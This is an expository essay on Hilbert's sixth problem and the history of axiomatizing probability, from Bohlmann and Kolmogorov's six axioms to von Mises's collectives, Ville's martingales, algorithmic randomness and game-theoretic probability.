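# Hilbert's sixth problem and the partial axiomatization of physics

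## What Hilbert asked for in 1900

In 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert asked mathematicians to give physics the kind of axiomatic foundation he had just given geometry. This request is the sixth in a list of 23 problems that grew out of his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August. He presented ten of them in the lecture, including the sixth, and published the full list afterwards. The sixth problem covers a field of work, whereas several of the others can be settled by proving or disproving one exact statement.

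Mathematicians have worked on the request in parts. Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms for probability in 1933, and others have written axiom systems for several physical theories. In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluid motion from the collisions of tiny balls. Nobody has solved the whole problem, and it is unclear what would count as a solution. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, face a similar task of dividing an open-ended goal into parts they can finish.

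### The wording

In one sentence of *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1902, translated into English by Mary Winston Newson), Hilbert proposed "to treat in the same manner, by means of axioms," the physical sciences "in which mathematics plays an important part", and placed "the theory of probabilities and mechanics" in the first rank. *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"* (Krengel, 2025) and *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Gorban, 2018) quote a version that also has the words "already today" before "mathematics". Those words limit the request to fields that were mathematically mature in 1900, which fits what Hilbert wrote elsewhere about when a science is ready for axioms.

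In about a page of elaboration, Hilbert asked that the study of the axioms of probability go together with "a rigorous and satisfactory development of the method of mean values in mathematical physics". He was thinking mainly of the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the pressure and heat of a gas by the motion of its molecules. No one can follow every molecule, so physicists work with averages, but in 1900 the steps they used to do this lacked proof.

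For mechanics, Hilbert pointed to recent books by the physicists Ernst Mach, Heinrich Hertz, Ludwig Boltzmann and Paul Volkmann, and invited mathematicians to join in. Boltzmann had "merely indicated" how one might pass, by taking limits, from "the atomistic view" of matter to the laws of motion of a continuum, which is matter that fills space without gaps, as water seems to. Hilbert wanted these steps worked out. This requires a proof that, as the particles become ever more numerous and ever smaller, their collective motion comes as close as one likes to that of the continuum. He was also interested in deriving the laws of rigid bodies from axioms about a material that fills all space, because this would help to settle whether axiom systems with opposite pictures of matter are equivalent.

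### What an axiom system is

"In the same manner" refers to a book Hilbert had published the year before. An axiom system is a short list of statements taken as given, from which the rest of a theory is deduced. In *The Foundations of Geometry*, the English edition of the 1899 book, Hilbert (1902) starts with three kinds of things, called points, straight lines and planes, which he does not define. Twenty axioms in five groups then fix how they relate. The first is that two distinct points always determine a straight line. Another, the parallel axiom, is that in a plane, through any point outside a given line, there is exactly one line that does not meet it.

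Since the axioms give all the information there is about points and lines, a proof may not rely on a mental picture of them. The historian Leo Corry (2006), in *The Origin of Hilbert's Axiomatic Method*, repeats Otto Blumenthal's recollection that Hilbert, his teacher, had joked about this years earlier. After hearing a lecture in Halle in 1891, Hilbert said that one must be able to replace "point, line, and plane" with "table, chair, and beer mug" without harm to the theorems.

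A list of axioms is *consistent* if no chain of logical steps from it ends in a contradiction. Nobody can check every chain, so Hilbert built a model, a collection of objects for which all the axioms hold. As the points of a plane he took pairs of numbers (x, y). A line is an equation ux + vy + w = 0, and a point lies on the line if its two numbers satisfy the equation. The first axiom, that two points determine a line, can then be checked with school algebra. For instance, x − y = 0 is the only line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hilbert used only the real numbers that one can reach from 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking the square root of 1 + ω², where ω is a number already reached. (Rotating a figure requires the square root.) Any contradiction among the axioms would also appear in the arithmetic of these numbers. Geometry is therefore consistent if arithmetic is,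 and the consistency of arithmetic became the second problem on the Paris list.

An axiom is *independent* of the others if it cannot be deduced from them. To prove independence, one again looks for a model, this time one in which the axiom fails while the others hold. For the parallel axiom, Hilbert used a construction that was already well known. Its points are the points of ordinary space inside a fixed sphere, and its lines are the parts of ordinary lines that lie inside the sphere. Two figures are congruent if a transformation that keeps straight lines straight and maps the sphere onto itself carries the first onto the second. A flat slice through the sphere is a disc whose lines are its chords. Through any point of the disc that is not on a given chord, there are many chords that don't meet the given one, because their extensions would cross it only outside the disc. The parallel axiom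 is therefore false in this model. The other axioms all hold, so the parallel axiom cannot be deduced from them.

The argument covers only half of the axiom. Hilbert could prove from the other groups of axioms that at least one parallel exists, but he had to assume that there is no more than one.

By *completeness*, Hilbert in 1899 meant something more modest than logicians have meant since Kurt Gödel's work of 1930. As Corry explains in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, Hilbert required that the axioms suffice to derive all the theorems already known in the field. This requirement therefore only makes sense for a science with an existing body of knowledge.

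In practice Hilbert applied these standards less strictly than later textbooks suggest. Several mathematicians soon found redundancies among his axioms. Corry's explanation is that Hilbert cared mainly about the relations between the five groups, each of which expresses one aspect of our intuition of space, and less about single axioms from different groups. Hilbert also wanted every axiom to be simple, containing no more than one idea, but he never gave a criterion for simplicity. The 1899 book gave consistency two pages, but by the following summer Hilbert was calling it the most important question one can ask about a set of axioms (*Mathematical Problems*, 2000 reprint).

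### Hertz, Boltzmann and an actuary

Corry argues from the notes of Hilbert's lecture courses that the idea behind the sixth problem held Hilbert's attention longer than any other on the list, from 1894 at the latest until 1932. Many historians used to dismiss the problem as a slip, or as a curiosity that a pure mathematician had added to an otherwise natural list.

In 1891, nine years before his Paris lecture, Hilbert told students in Königsberg that geometry differs in kind from algebra and number theory. He argued that we know space through the senses, and that pure thought can no more uncover its properties than it can uncover the law of gravitation. In notes for an 1894 course, which Corry quotes, he went further and wrote that mechanics first of all, and then optics and the theory of electricity, should follow the model of geometry. This early evidence suggests that Hilbert axiomatized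 geometry because he regarded it as the physical science that had matured first, rather than inventing a method for pure mathematics and later applying it to physics.

Much of this came from Hertz, whose *Principles of Mechanics* appeared in 1894, after his death. Hilbert's friend Hermann Minkowski had been close to Hertz in Bonn and passed on his enthusiasm for the book. Hertz described physical theories as pictures we form of things, and proposed three standards for choosing among them. A picture has to be permissible (roughly, free of contradiction), correct, and appropriate, by which Hertz meant distinct and simple. Corry traces Hilbert's demands for independence and simplicity to this last standard.

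Boltzmann's influence is harder to establish. Some months before Paris, Hilbert met him in Munich, where Boltzmann gave a talk on recent physics and said he would not be so rash as to lift the veil that conceals the future. Hilbert opened his Paris lecture by asking who would not be glad to lift it. Corry suggests that the Munich talk directly prompted the sixth problem. The shared phrase is weak evidence for that, but deriving the laws of continua from atoms was Boltzmann's project, and Hilbert credits him with it by name.

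The third source is a set of lectures on insurance mathematics by Georg Bohlmann, an actuarial mathematician at Göttingen. It is the only work Hilbert cited for the axioms of probability. Krengel found that the lectures are about teaching actuarial mathematics in high schools. Their only link to Hilbert's problem is a footnote citing an encyclopedia article in which Bohlmann set out axioms for probability, and that article appeared only after the Paris lecture. Krengel concludes that it mattered to Hilbert to cite Bohlmann, though the text itself was unimportant, and that Bohlmann probably suggested this part of the problem. He finds no hint that Hilbert thought about axioms for probability before he knew of Bohlmann's work. This evidence is circumstantial, since Krengel produces no record of a conversation between the two, but his conclusion would explain an otherwise puzzling citation.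 It is also compatible with Corry's account of Boltzmann, which concerns mechanics.

Readers have often wondered why Hilbert counted probability among the physical sciences. According to Corry, the notes of a course Hilbert gave in 1905 show that he was thinking of its uses in the theory of gases, in insurance and in the treatment of errors in astronomical observations.

### What the axioms were for

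In a letter to the logician Gottlob Frege dated 29 December 1899, which Corry quotes, Hilbert complained that physicists add one axiom after another without checking it against their earlier assumptions, and so "often allow sheer nonsense to appear in their investigations". He told Frege that one of the main purposes of his geometry book had been to avoid this mistake. Corry thinks Hilbert had in mind the kinetic theory of gases, whose conceptual basis was then in some disorder.

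In the sixth problem, Hilbert made it the mathematician's duty to test whether each hypothesis a physicist adds is compatible with the earlier ones. He observed that physicists rely for this on experiments or on "a certain physical intuition", which is not enough in a logical construction. He also saw a side benefit in trying to prove that a set of assumptions is compatible, because anyone who does so first has to state them exactly.

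He also prescribed an order of work, starting with a small number of axioms that cover as large a class of phenomena as possible, then adding axioms to arrive step by step at the more special theories. In geometry, for example, the theorems that don't depend on the parallel axiom hold both in Euclid's geometry and in the one inside the sphere, and adding that axiom leaves only Euclid's. In 1893 Hilbert had told the mathematician Felix Klein that the principal task of non-Euclidean geometry was to build up the possible geometries in this way, introducing one elementary axiom after another until only Euclid's remains. In physics, likewise, he wanted mathematicians to study all logically possible theories along with those that come near to reality.

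A theory in this form is easier to repair. Hilbert's favourite example was Carl Friedrich Gauss's measurement of the angles of a triangle between three mountain peaks near Hannover. (Historians disagree on whether Gauss meant it as a test of Euclidean geometry.) The angles added up to two right angles as closely as Gauss could measure. If a better measurement ever found a difference, one would know to replace the parallel axiom and keep the rest.

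Hilbert did not expect axioms to create new physics. He told his students in 1905 that science is not built like a house, with the foundations laid first. Scientists build comfortable rooms as soon as they can, and shore up the foundations when the rooms begin to strain them. He also didn't think that axioms determine how they should be applied. He wrote to Frege that it takes "a certain measure of good will and tactfulness" to decide what in the world will stand for a point or a line, for example the smallest possible bodies and rays of light. Logic can show what follows from the axioms of a physical theory, but experiments have to decide whether the theory describes anything.

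### Three ways to describe a gas

The passage from atoms to continua runs through three descriptions of the same gas, which Gorban calls mechanical, kinetic and continuum.

In the mechanical description, a gas consists of many particles. The position and velocity of every particle at one moment describe the gas fully, and Newton's laws then determine what happens next. A litre of air holds more than 10,000 billion billion molecules, so this description is exact but far too long to use.

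The kinetic description gives the number of particles near each place that are moving at each velocity, without tracking individual particles. This velocity distribution changes as particles move from place to place and as collisions change their velocities. Boltzmann wrote down the equation for that change. The description involves probability because the distribution gives the chance of finding a particle near a given place with a given velocity, and because Boltzmann had to assume that two particles about to collide are statistically independent.

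The continuum description leaves out even the spread of velocities. It gives only the density of the gas, its average velocity (in effect, the wind) and its temperature at each place. These are the quantities in the equations that engineers use for air and water.

Each step discards information, so each needs its own proof that the coarser description stays accurate over time. Gorban thinks that Hilbert took the kinetic level for granted as the intermediate stage, and notes that some mathematicians have since tried to go from particles to fluids without it. If one does go through the kinetic level, Hilbert's "method of mean values" leads from particles to a velocity distribution, so the limiting process he wanted for mechanics depends on the rigour he wanted for probability.

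### Three tasks under one heading

Earlier in the same lecture, Hilbert had said that one must be able to establish the correctness of a solution in a finite number of steps, from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses contained in the statement of the problem. The sixth problem does not meet this standard. Corry calls it a general task "for whose complete fulfillment Hilbert set no clear criteria", and Gorban calls it a programmatic call with two specific problems inside it. Hilbert advised that in such cases one should find simpler problems and solve those first, by methods that can be generalized. The sixth problem contains at least three tasks, which differ considerably in how one could tell when they were finished.

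One task is to write axioms for a single theory, such as probability or mechanics. It is finished when the axioms are consistent (at least if arithmetic is), none can be derived from the others, and together they imply what specialists already know about the theory. Mathematicians can check all of this, though some judgement remains, since one theory may have two good lists of axioms and people may disagree about which results a list should imply. If the theory has stopped changing, they have something definite to compare the list with. Hilbert conceded in 1899 that mechanics had not reached that point, because physicists were still rearranging its basic concepts.

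Another task is to derive one theory from another, as with particles and fluids. The result is a theorem, which has to state the starting laws, the resulting equations, the limit that connects them, and the conditions (initial states of the gas and length of time) under which the connection holds. Once these are stated, the proof is either right or wrong, but people can still dispute whether the conditions are broad enough. A derivation that holds only for a gas near equilibrium, or only for a very short time, may be correct and still fall well short of what Hilbert wanted. Hilbert worked on this task himself in a 1912 study of Boltzmann's equation.

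The most ambitious task is to find a single foundation for all of physics. Hilbert did not explicitly ask for one in 1900, but it is a natural reading of his title, "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics", and of his plan to begin with a few axioms of the widest possible scope. By 1915 he was presenting his equations of gravitation as part of a foundation for physics as a whole. There is no agreed test for success at this task. The standard of completeness does not work because it refers to the known results of a field, and physics keeps acquiring new ones. Quantum mechanics, for example, arrived a quarter of a century after the lecture with a way of calculating probabilities that did not fit the classical one. Consistency is not enough either, because many consistent systems do not describe the actual world. No finite series of logical steps could establish that a set of axioms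 covers everything in nature, including what nobody has observed yet.

Gorban doubts that the third task can be finished. Physicists may find a true theory of everything, if one exists. But he writes that they may instead always have a web of standard models that contradict each other in places and are known to be wrong in others, as applied science already does. In that case, mathematicians could keep axiomatizing single theories and proving links between them without ever completing the task.

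## Axioms for probability

Mathematicians usually regard probability as the part of Hilbert's sixth problem that has been solved. Kolmogorov published six axioms in 1933, and nearly all later work in the field uses them. The axioms establish how to calculate with probabilities, but they leave open what a probability is and how experience could show that an event has one. These questions bear on Hilbert's problem because he classed probability among the physical sciences.

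### Equally likely cases

In 1900 textbooks still defined probability as Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre had in the early eighteenth century. The probability of an event was the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of cases. A die has six equally likely faces and three of them are even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 1/2. Two rules follow by counting. Under the addition rule, the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Under the multiplication rule, the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A happens.

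The definition is weak because "equally likely" seems to mean "equally probable", and counting cannot show which cases are equally likely. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, the main history of these events, retell a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If two points are chosen at random on a sphere, how likely are they to lie within a sixth of a degree of each other? About 2 millionths of the sphere's surface lies this close to the first point, which gives one answer. But one can also draw the great circle through both points (a circle that halves the sphere, like the equator) and divide it into 2,160 arcs of a sixth of a degree. Two of these arcs touch the first point, which gives a probability of 2/2,160, more than 400 times the first answer. Bertrand thought both answers equally valid.

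People also disagreed about how the calculations relate to the world. Antoine-Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that the only connection is through events of vanishingly small probability, which are physically impossible. The theory then predicts, for example, that the frequency of heads in a very long series of tosses will stay close to 1/2. The leading French probabilists accepted this rule, which later authors named Cournot's principle. In Germany, the philosopher Johannes von Kries and many after him rejected it because an event of small probability can still happen. Shafer and Vovk think the classical theory was better than its reputation, since those who understood it could solve Bertrand's puzzles. But even Henri Poincaré, who was one of them, wrote that one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability.

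### From Bohlmann to Borel

Georg Bohlmann, the actuarial mathematician whom Hilbert cited, took a small step in 1901 by calling the addition and multiplication rules axioms, where the textbooks derived them from equally likely cases. Ugo Broggi, who wrote his dissertation under Hilbert in 1907, kept only the addition rule and the axiom that an event sure to happen has probability 1. He then went back to defining probability as a ratio and merely checked that the ratio satisfies his axioms. He also wrongly believed that the addition rule for two events implies the same rule for infinitely many.

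That stronger rule is *countable additivity*. If no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of the infinite series of their probabilities. For example, when a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the first head may come on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These add up to 1, so a head eventually comes up with probability 1.

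Émile Borel had introduced this kind of addition in the 1890s to measure the length of complicated sets of numbers, and Henri Lebesgue made it the basis of *measure theory*, the general theory of length, area and volume. In 1909 Borel brought it into probability with the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the fraction of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses tends to 1/2 with probability 1. His proof had gaps, which others soon filled. Borel distrusted countable additivity for probabilities and did not find it absurd that infinitely many zero probabilities could add up to more than zero.

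Two further ideas prepared the way for Kolmogorov. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet made measure theory independent of geometry, so that it could apply to sets of any objects, including functions. In 1922 the Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky proposed a purely mathematical calculus of "valences", numbers assigned to cases so that the valences of a case's subdivisions add up to its own. He treated classical probabilities and observed frequencies as different interpretations of valences.

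### Von Mises's random sequences

Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician, took Hilbert's classification more literally. Bienvenu and Shen explain in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) that, in his view, probability theory describes repetitive events such as coin tosses, much as geometry describes space. In 1919 he based it on the *collective*, an infinite sequence of outcomes that satisfies two axioms. First, the fraction of each outcome tends to a limit, which is its probability. Second, this limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence chosen by a rule that uses only the earlier outcomes to decide whether to include the next one. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because choosing every second toss gives only tails.

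The second axiom means that no system for choosing when to bet can beat the casino. Von Mises regarded this as a fact of experience and, according to *Randomness*, compared its role to that of the energy principle in physics.

If one allows every conceivable rule, there are no collectives with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because some rule will happen to pick exactly the tosses that land heads. In the 1930s Abraham Wald showed that collectives do exist for any countable list of rules (one that can be numbered first, second, third and so on), and such lists seemed enough for practice.

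The French mathematician Jean Ville then showed in 1939 that the axioms admit sequences nobody would call random. For any countable list of rules, there is a collective in which heads has probability 1/2 but never outnumbers tails. With a fair coin, heads would take the lead again and again with probability 1. For a finite list, the construction groups tosses by which rules would select them, before choosing their outcomes, and alternates tails and heads within each group, starting with tails. Each rule selects all the tosses in certain groups, so half of the tosses it selects are heads in the long run. Heads never takes the lead because each head has an earlier tail in its group to match it. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* (Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, 2018) extends this to infinite lists by bringing in each later rule only after the earlier ones have had enough tosses to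 balance.

Ville proposed to let the gambler vary the stakes as well. Someone starts with one unit of money and may bet any part of it on the next toss at even odds, but may not borrow. If m(x) is the capital after a series of results x, then

m(x) = ½ [m(x, heads) + m(x, tails)].

Ville called such a function a *martingale*. A gambler who bets a small fixed sum on tails every time against Ville's own sequence never goes into debt, and if the lead of tails grows without limit, so do the gambler's winnings. Another strategy works if the lead stays small. More generally, a set of sequences has probability zero exactly when some martingale grows without bound on every sequence in the set. William Feller reviewed one of Ville's first papers and could see no reason for the change. By 1939 most probabilists had adopted another foundation.

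### Kolmogorov's six axioms

Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his 1933 book, starts from a set E of outcomes and a collection F of subsets of E, which are the events. If one tosses a coin twice, E has four outcomes, and the event "both tosses agree" contains two of them. As Hilbert did with points and lines, Kolmogorov leaves open what the outcomes are. His axioms, slightly reworded, are these:

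- I. If A and B are in F, so are the events "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
- II. F contains E.
- III. Each event A in F has a number P(A), its probability, which is zero or more.
- IV. P(E) = 1.
- V. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- VI. If each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to zero.

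Given the first five axioms, Axiom VI amounts to countable additivity. Suppose an event A is the union of an infinite sequence of events, no two of which overlap, and let Rₙ be what remains of A after the first n are removed. By Axiom V, P(A) is the sum of the first n probabilities plus P(Rₙ). The remainders shrink as n grows, and no outcome belongs to all of them, so by Axiom VI P(Rₙ) tends to zero and the infinite series adds up to P(A).

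Such a function P is a measure whose total is 1. The multiplication rule becomes the definition of *conditional probability*, in which the probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Two events are *independent* if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Kolmogorov thought the concept of independence distinguishes probability from the rest of measure theory.

Kolmogorov proved his axioms consistent by giving a model with a single outcome. When there are infinitely many events, Axiom VI is independent of the others. He called the system incomplete because different problems call for different outcomes and probabilities. The system does well on completeness in Hilbert's 1899 sense, because the standard theorems of probability follow from it. Little of the mathematics was new. Shafer and Vovk trace the main parts to earlier authors, and see Kolmogorov's originality in bringing them together and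 in giving the abstract theory the name "probability".

### An endless series of coin tosses

For an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, the outcomes are all infinite sequences of heads and tails. The first n tosses have 2ⁿ possible results, each with probability 1/2ⁿ, so an event that depends only on these tosses and contains k of the results has probability k/2ⁿ. Describing the same event by a longer run of tosses gives the same probability, since each result of n tosses splits into two results of n + 1 tosses, each half as probable. Counting then shows that the first five axioms hold for all events that depend on finitely many tosses.

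For Axiom VI, take events A₁, A₂, A₃, … of this kind, each containing the next, and suppose that none is empty. Pick a sequence from each event. Infinitely many of these sequences agree on the first toss, infinitely many of those also agree on the second, and so on. The agreed results form a new sequence. Whether a sequence belongs to Aₙ depends on finitely many tosses, and on those tosses the new sequence agrees with one picked from Aₙ or from a later event inside it. The new sequence therefore belongs to every Aₙ. So if no sequence belongs to all the events, one of them must be empty, and the probabilities are zero from that event on.

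"The fraction of heads tends to 1/2" is not yet an event, because no finite number of tosses decides it. Kolmogorov used his extension theorem to include such statements. By this theorem, probabilities that satisfy all six axioms extend in exactly one way to the smallest collection that contains the original events and is closed under countable combinations. To find the probability of a set in that collection, one covers it with a finite or countable list of the original events and adds up their probabilities. The set's probability is the greatest lower bound of all such sums. For instance, the single sequence "heads for ever" lies inside the event "the first n tosses are heads" for every n, so its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n and must be zero.

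Kolmogorov stated the strong law without proof, but for coin tosses the tools in his book suffice. Score each head as +1/2 and each tail as −1/2. The average score after n tosses is then the amount by which the fraction of heads misses 1/2. If one squares this average, one gets n terms equal to 1/4, plus products of the scores of different tosses, all divided by n². The products have mean zero because the tosses are independent, so the mean of the squared miss is 1/(4n). If the miss is at least ε with probability p, this mean is at least pε². It follows that

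p ≤ 1/(4nε²).

For 10,000 tosses and ε = 0.05 the bound is 1 per cent. Bernoulli's older theorem, that a large miss is improbable at any one late stage, follows at once. The strong law concerns all late stages together, and its proof starts with only the stages n = 1, 4, 9, …, k², …, where the bounds are 1/(4k²ε²) and have a finite sum. The bounds for every n do not, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. By countable additivity, the probability of a miss at any square from k² onwards is at most the sum of the bounds from there on, which is as small as one likes for large k. So with probability 1 only finitely many squares show a miss of ε or more. Between k² and the next square there are only 2k tosses, which can shift the fraction of heads by at most 2/k, and this tends to 0 as k grows. The same argument applies to ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The exceptional sequences for each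 value have probability zero, and by countable additivity all of them together still have probability zero. In every other sequence the fraction of heads tends to 1/2.

Nobody can observe such a limit. Kolmogorov admitted that the sets added by the extension are generally "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world". He defended their use by arguing that no contradiction can result when a calculation uses ideal events to find the probability of an observable one.

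### Conditioning on an event of probability zero

The formula for conditional probability fails if P(A) = 0, since it divides zero by zero. Such cases are common in physics. For example, one may ask how likely a pollen grain jittering in water is to be in some region a second from now, given its exact position now, but its being at that exact position has probability zero. In 1931 Kolmogorov had taken conditional probabilities of this type as given and built on them a theory of *Markov processes*, whose future depends on the past only through the present state. In 1933 he showed how to derive them from the probabilities of the whole process.

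He did not define the conditional probability for one value at a time. Let u be the quantity that one observes. He looked for a function p(u) that gives the right answer on average over every set S of values:

P(B happens and u lies in S) = the integral of p(u) over S,

where the integral weights each value of u by its probability. A theorem that Otton Nikodym had proved in 1930 guarantees that p exists, and that two such functions can differ only on a set of values with probability zero. At a single value of probability zero, one can therefore change p at will, and the conditional probability there has no meaning apart from the function as a whole.

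This resolves Bertrand's puzzle. Suppose one learns the longitude of a random point on the globe and asks about its latitude. A narrow wedge between two meridians is widest at the equator and shrinks to nothing at the poles, so the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator with probability 1/2. Bertrand's assumption that equal arcs are equally likely would give 1/3. That assumption would be right if one had instead learned that the point lay in a thin band of uniform width around the same circle. The answer therefore depends on how one learned that the point was on the circle. Borel had explained this in 1909, and Kolmogorov made it a rule that one must specify the whole family of alternatives to which the circle belongs.

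In 1948 Jean Dieudonné found that, for some strange sets of outcomes, the conditional probabilities Kolmogorov defined do not fit together into a probability measure for each value of u. Others then worked out conditions that exclude these cases. Kolmogorov's construction also had a problem with continuous time, because "the path of the particle has no jumps" does not count as an event in it. Joseph Doob and others fixed this by the 1950s without changing the six axioms.

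### De Finetti's objection

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti debated countable additivity with Fréchet in 1930. The standard example against requiring it is a lottery that draws one positive whole number and favours none. If every number has the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough numbers add up to more than 1. If every number has probability zero, countable additivity implies that the probability that some number is drawn is also zero. Axiom VI therefore rules out such a lottery, though the first five axioms permit it. For de Finetti, a probability was a person's degree of belief. He argued that someone with no reason to favour any number is not irrational, so an axiom of probability should not exclude that state of mind for the convenience of mathematicians.

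One reply is that such a person should be willing to give away a ticket on every number, and would then be certain to pay out a prize. De Finetti rejected this because he counted only finite collections of bets. Kolmogorov gave the more usual reply, which is practical. He wrote that it is almost impossible to explain what Axiom VI means in experience, since we only observe finitely many events. He "arbitrarily" limited himself to models that satisfy it because many different kinds of researchers had found this expedient.

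Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, shows that without Axiom VI there is a probability on endless series of trials under which an event has probability zero on each trial, yet happens at some point with probability 1. For any fixed number of trials, the predictions are the same as for an event that never happens. De Finetti was therefore right that finite experience does not oblige anyone to accept the axiom. But without it, one can no longer bound the probability of a miss at some late stage by adding up the bounds for single stages, so the proof of the strong law fails.

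### Frequency, belief or propensity

The axioms fit several accounts of what a probability is. On the frequency account, a probability is the share of trials in a long series in which an event happens. This makes it measurable, but a single event, such as the outcome of one election, then has no probability. Limits of frequencies also need not satisfy Axiom VI. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, …, each number has a limiting frequency of zero, but the set of all the numbers has a limiting frequency of one.

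If a probability is a degree of belief, it is the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Following the addition rule then protects the person from certain loss. For example, someone who breaks the rule by selling a bet on rain for 0.5 and a bet on no rain for 0.4 takes in 0.9 and must pay out 1 whatever the weather. This interpretation covers single events, but it allows two people to assign different probabilities to the same event without either breaking a rule. That is a problem for physics, because a radioactive atom seems to have its chance of decay whatever anyone believes.

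The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a *propensity*, a tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a result. One difficulty is that conditional probabilities run in both directions. A machine can have a tendency to make faulty parts, but the axioms also give a probability that the machine made a part, given that the part is faulty, and a faulty part has no tendency to have come from one machine rather than another.

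Kolmogorov favours the frequency interpretation, in a two-page section that he tells purely mathematical readers to skip. He assumes a set of conditions that can be repeated any number of times. Under further conditions, which he does not discuss, an event A has a number P(A) with two properties. By his Principle A, one can be practically certain that the frequency of the event over a large number of repetitions will differ only slightly from P(A). By Principle B, if P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not happen on a single occasion. He then uses the behaviour of frequencies to motivate the first five axioms. For example, the counts of two mutually exclusive events add up, so it seems appropriate that their probabilities should add up too.

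Principle B is Cournot's principle. It would seem to make Principle A superfluous if it also applied to n repetitions treated as one big experiment, because by the bound 1/(4nε²) a large gap between frequency and probability is itself an event of small probability. Kolmogorov had not assumed that it applied in this way. Vovk is more convinced by another reason for keeping Principle A, which is that it gives a way to measure a probability and motivates the axioms before there are any theorems.

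Kolmogorov also remarks that an event of probability zero may occur in a long enough series of trials. Vovk points out that this agrees with Axioms I to V, as his example proves, but conflicts with Axiom VI, which Kolmogorov introduced only in the next chapter. Shafer and Vovk suggest that these pages had little influence partly because many random processes run only once, so nobody can repeat the conditions.

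### How much of this part is solved

As a single mathematical theory, probability meets Hilbert's standards. Gorban writes that the foundation "seemed to be finalized" in the 1930s, and later repairs did not change the axioms. The axioms do not specify what probability means, but this is arguably not a defect, since Hilbert's axioms for geometry do not specify how to apply them either.

Yet geometry is easier to test. Once we take light rays as the straight lines, a measurement can show that a theorem about triangles is false of them. No finite series of tosses can contradict the statement that heads has probability 1/2, because every series is possible if the statement is true. Testing it requires an extra rule, such as Principle B, and a decision about how small a probability must be to count as "very small". Borel proposed one in a million on the human scale and 1 in 10⁵⁰ on the cosmic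 scale, but these are judgements that the axioms do not supply. The axioms also do not specify which probabilities to assign to the initial state of a gas, which is where Hilbert most wanted to use them. Quantum mechanics, moreover, has its own rules for calculating probabilities. The common verdict is right about the mathematics of 1933, but that mathematics was only part of what Hilbert had asked for.

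### Random sequences and computers

A hundred heads in a row has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, the same as any other particular result of a hundred tosses. Yet anyone who saw it would suspect the coin, and the axioms do not explain why. In the 1960s Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff independently found that the difference between such a sequence and a typical one could be expressed by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a hundred heads. But there are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so they can print fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible results. According to Vovk, Kolmogorov conceded in the preface to a later Russian edition of his book that the two pages on experience had a fundamental limitation, and referred readers to this newer work.

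Per Martin-Löf, who knew of Kolmogorov's ideas, defined randomness for infinite sequences in 1966. A test is a program that, for every k, lists events with a total probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it lies in one of the listed events, and it is random if it passes every test. The sequences that fail any given test have probability zero. Since there are only countably many programs, the set of all sequences that fail at least one test also has probability zero. Ville's sequences, in which heads never outnumber tails, fail a test. *Some thoughts upon axiomatized languages with estension tools* notes that the definition therefore escapes Ville's objection to von Mises.

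This defines a single random sequence mathematically, but the definition is less useful in physics. A random sequence stays random if one changes its first million tosses, so no experiment can show that a sequence is random. A universal test includes all the others, but no algorithm can complete it and certify a sequence as random. For such reasons, *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) rejects the definition as unsatisfactory. Martin-Löf's tests also presuppose a probability, since they refer to events of small probability. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) therefore revives von Mises's plan, with Martin-Löf's sequences replacing collectives as the basic objects.

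### Probability as a betting game

Since 2001, Shafer and Vovk have developed Ville's idea into a separate foundation for probability, called *game-theoretic probability*. A player called Skeptic bets on each toss at stated odds, never risking more than the capital in hand. A second player, Reality, then chooses the result. Reality may know the bet and choose in any way, so the tosses need not be assumed random. The law of large numbers becomes the statement that Skeptic has a strategy for becoming infinitely rich unless the fraction of heads tends to 1/2.

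One such strategy is to bet a fixed share ε of the current capital on heads every time. After h heads and t tails, one unit has become

(1 + ε)ʰ (1 − ε)ᵗ.

With ε = 0.1, a series of 600 heads and 400 tails turns one unit into about 3.4 million. Taking logarithms shows that if the capital stays bounded, the surplus of heads over tails cannot in the long run exceed a share ε of all tosses (for ε up to 1/2). Skeptic therefore divides the first unit among infinitely many accounts, with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and for each value bets on heads from one account and on tails from another. If the fraction of heads does not converge to 1/2, at least one account grows without limit.

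*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) describes game-theoretic probability as a constructive refinement of Kolmogorov's theory. His theory does not distinguish between events of probability zero, whereas the game requires an explicit strategy, which differs from event to event. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) uses the game to analyse an experiment in quantum physics.

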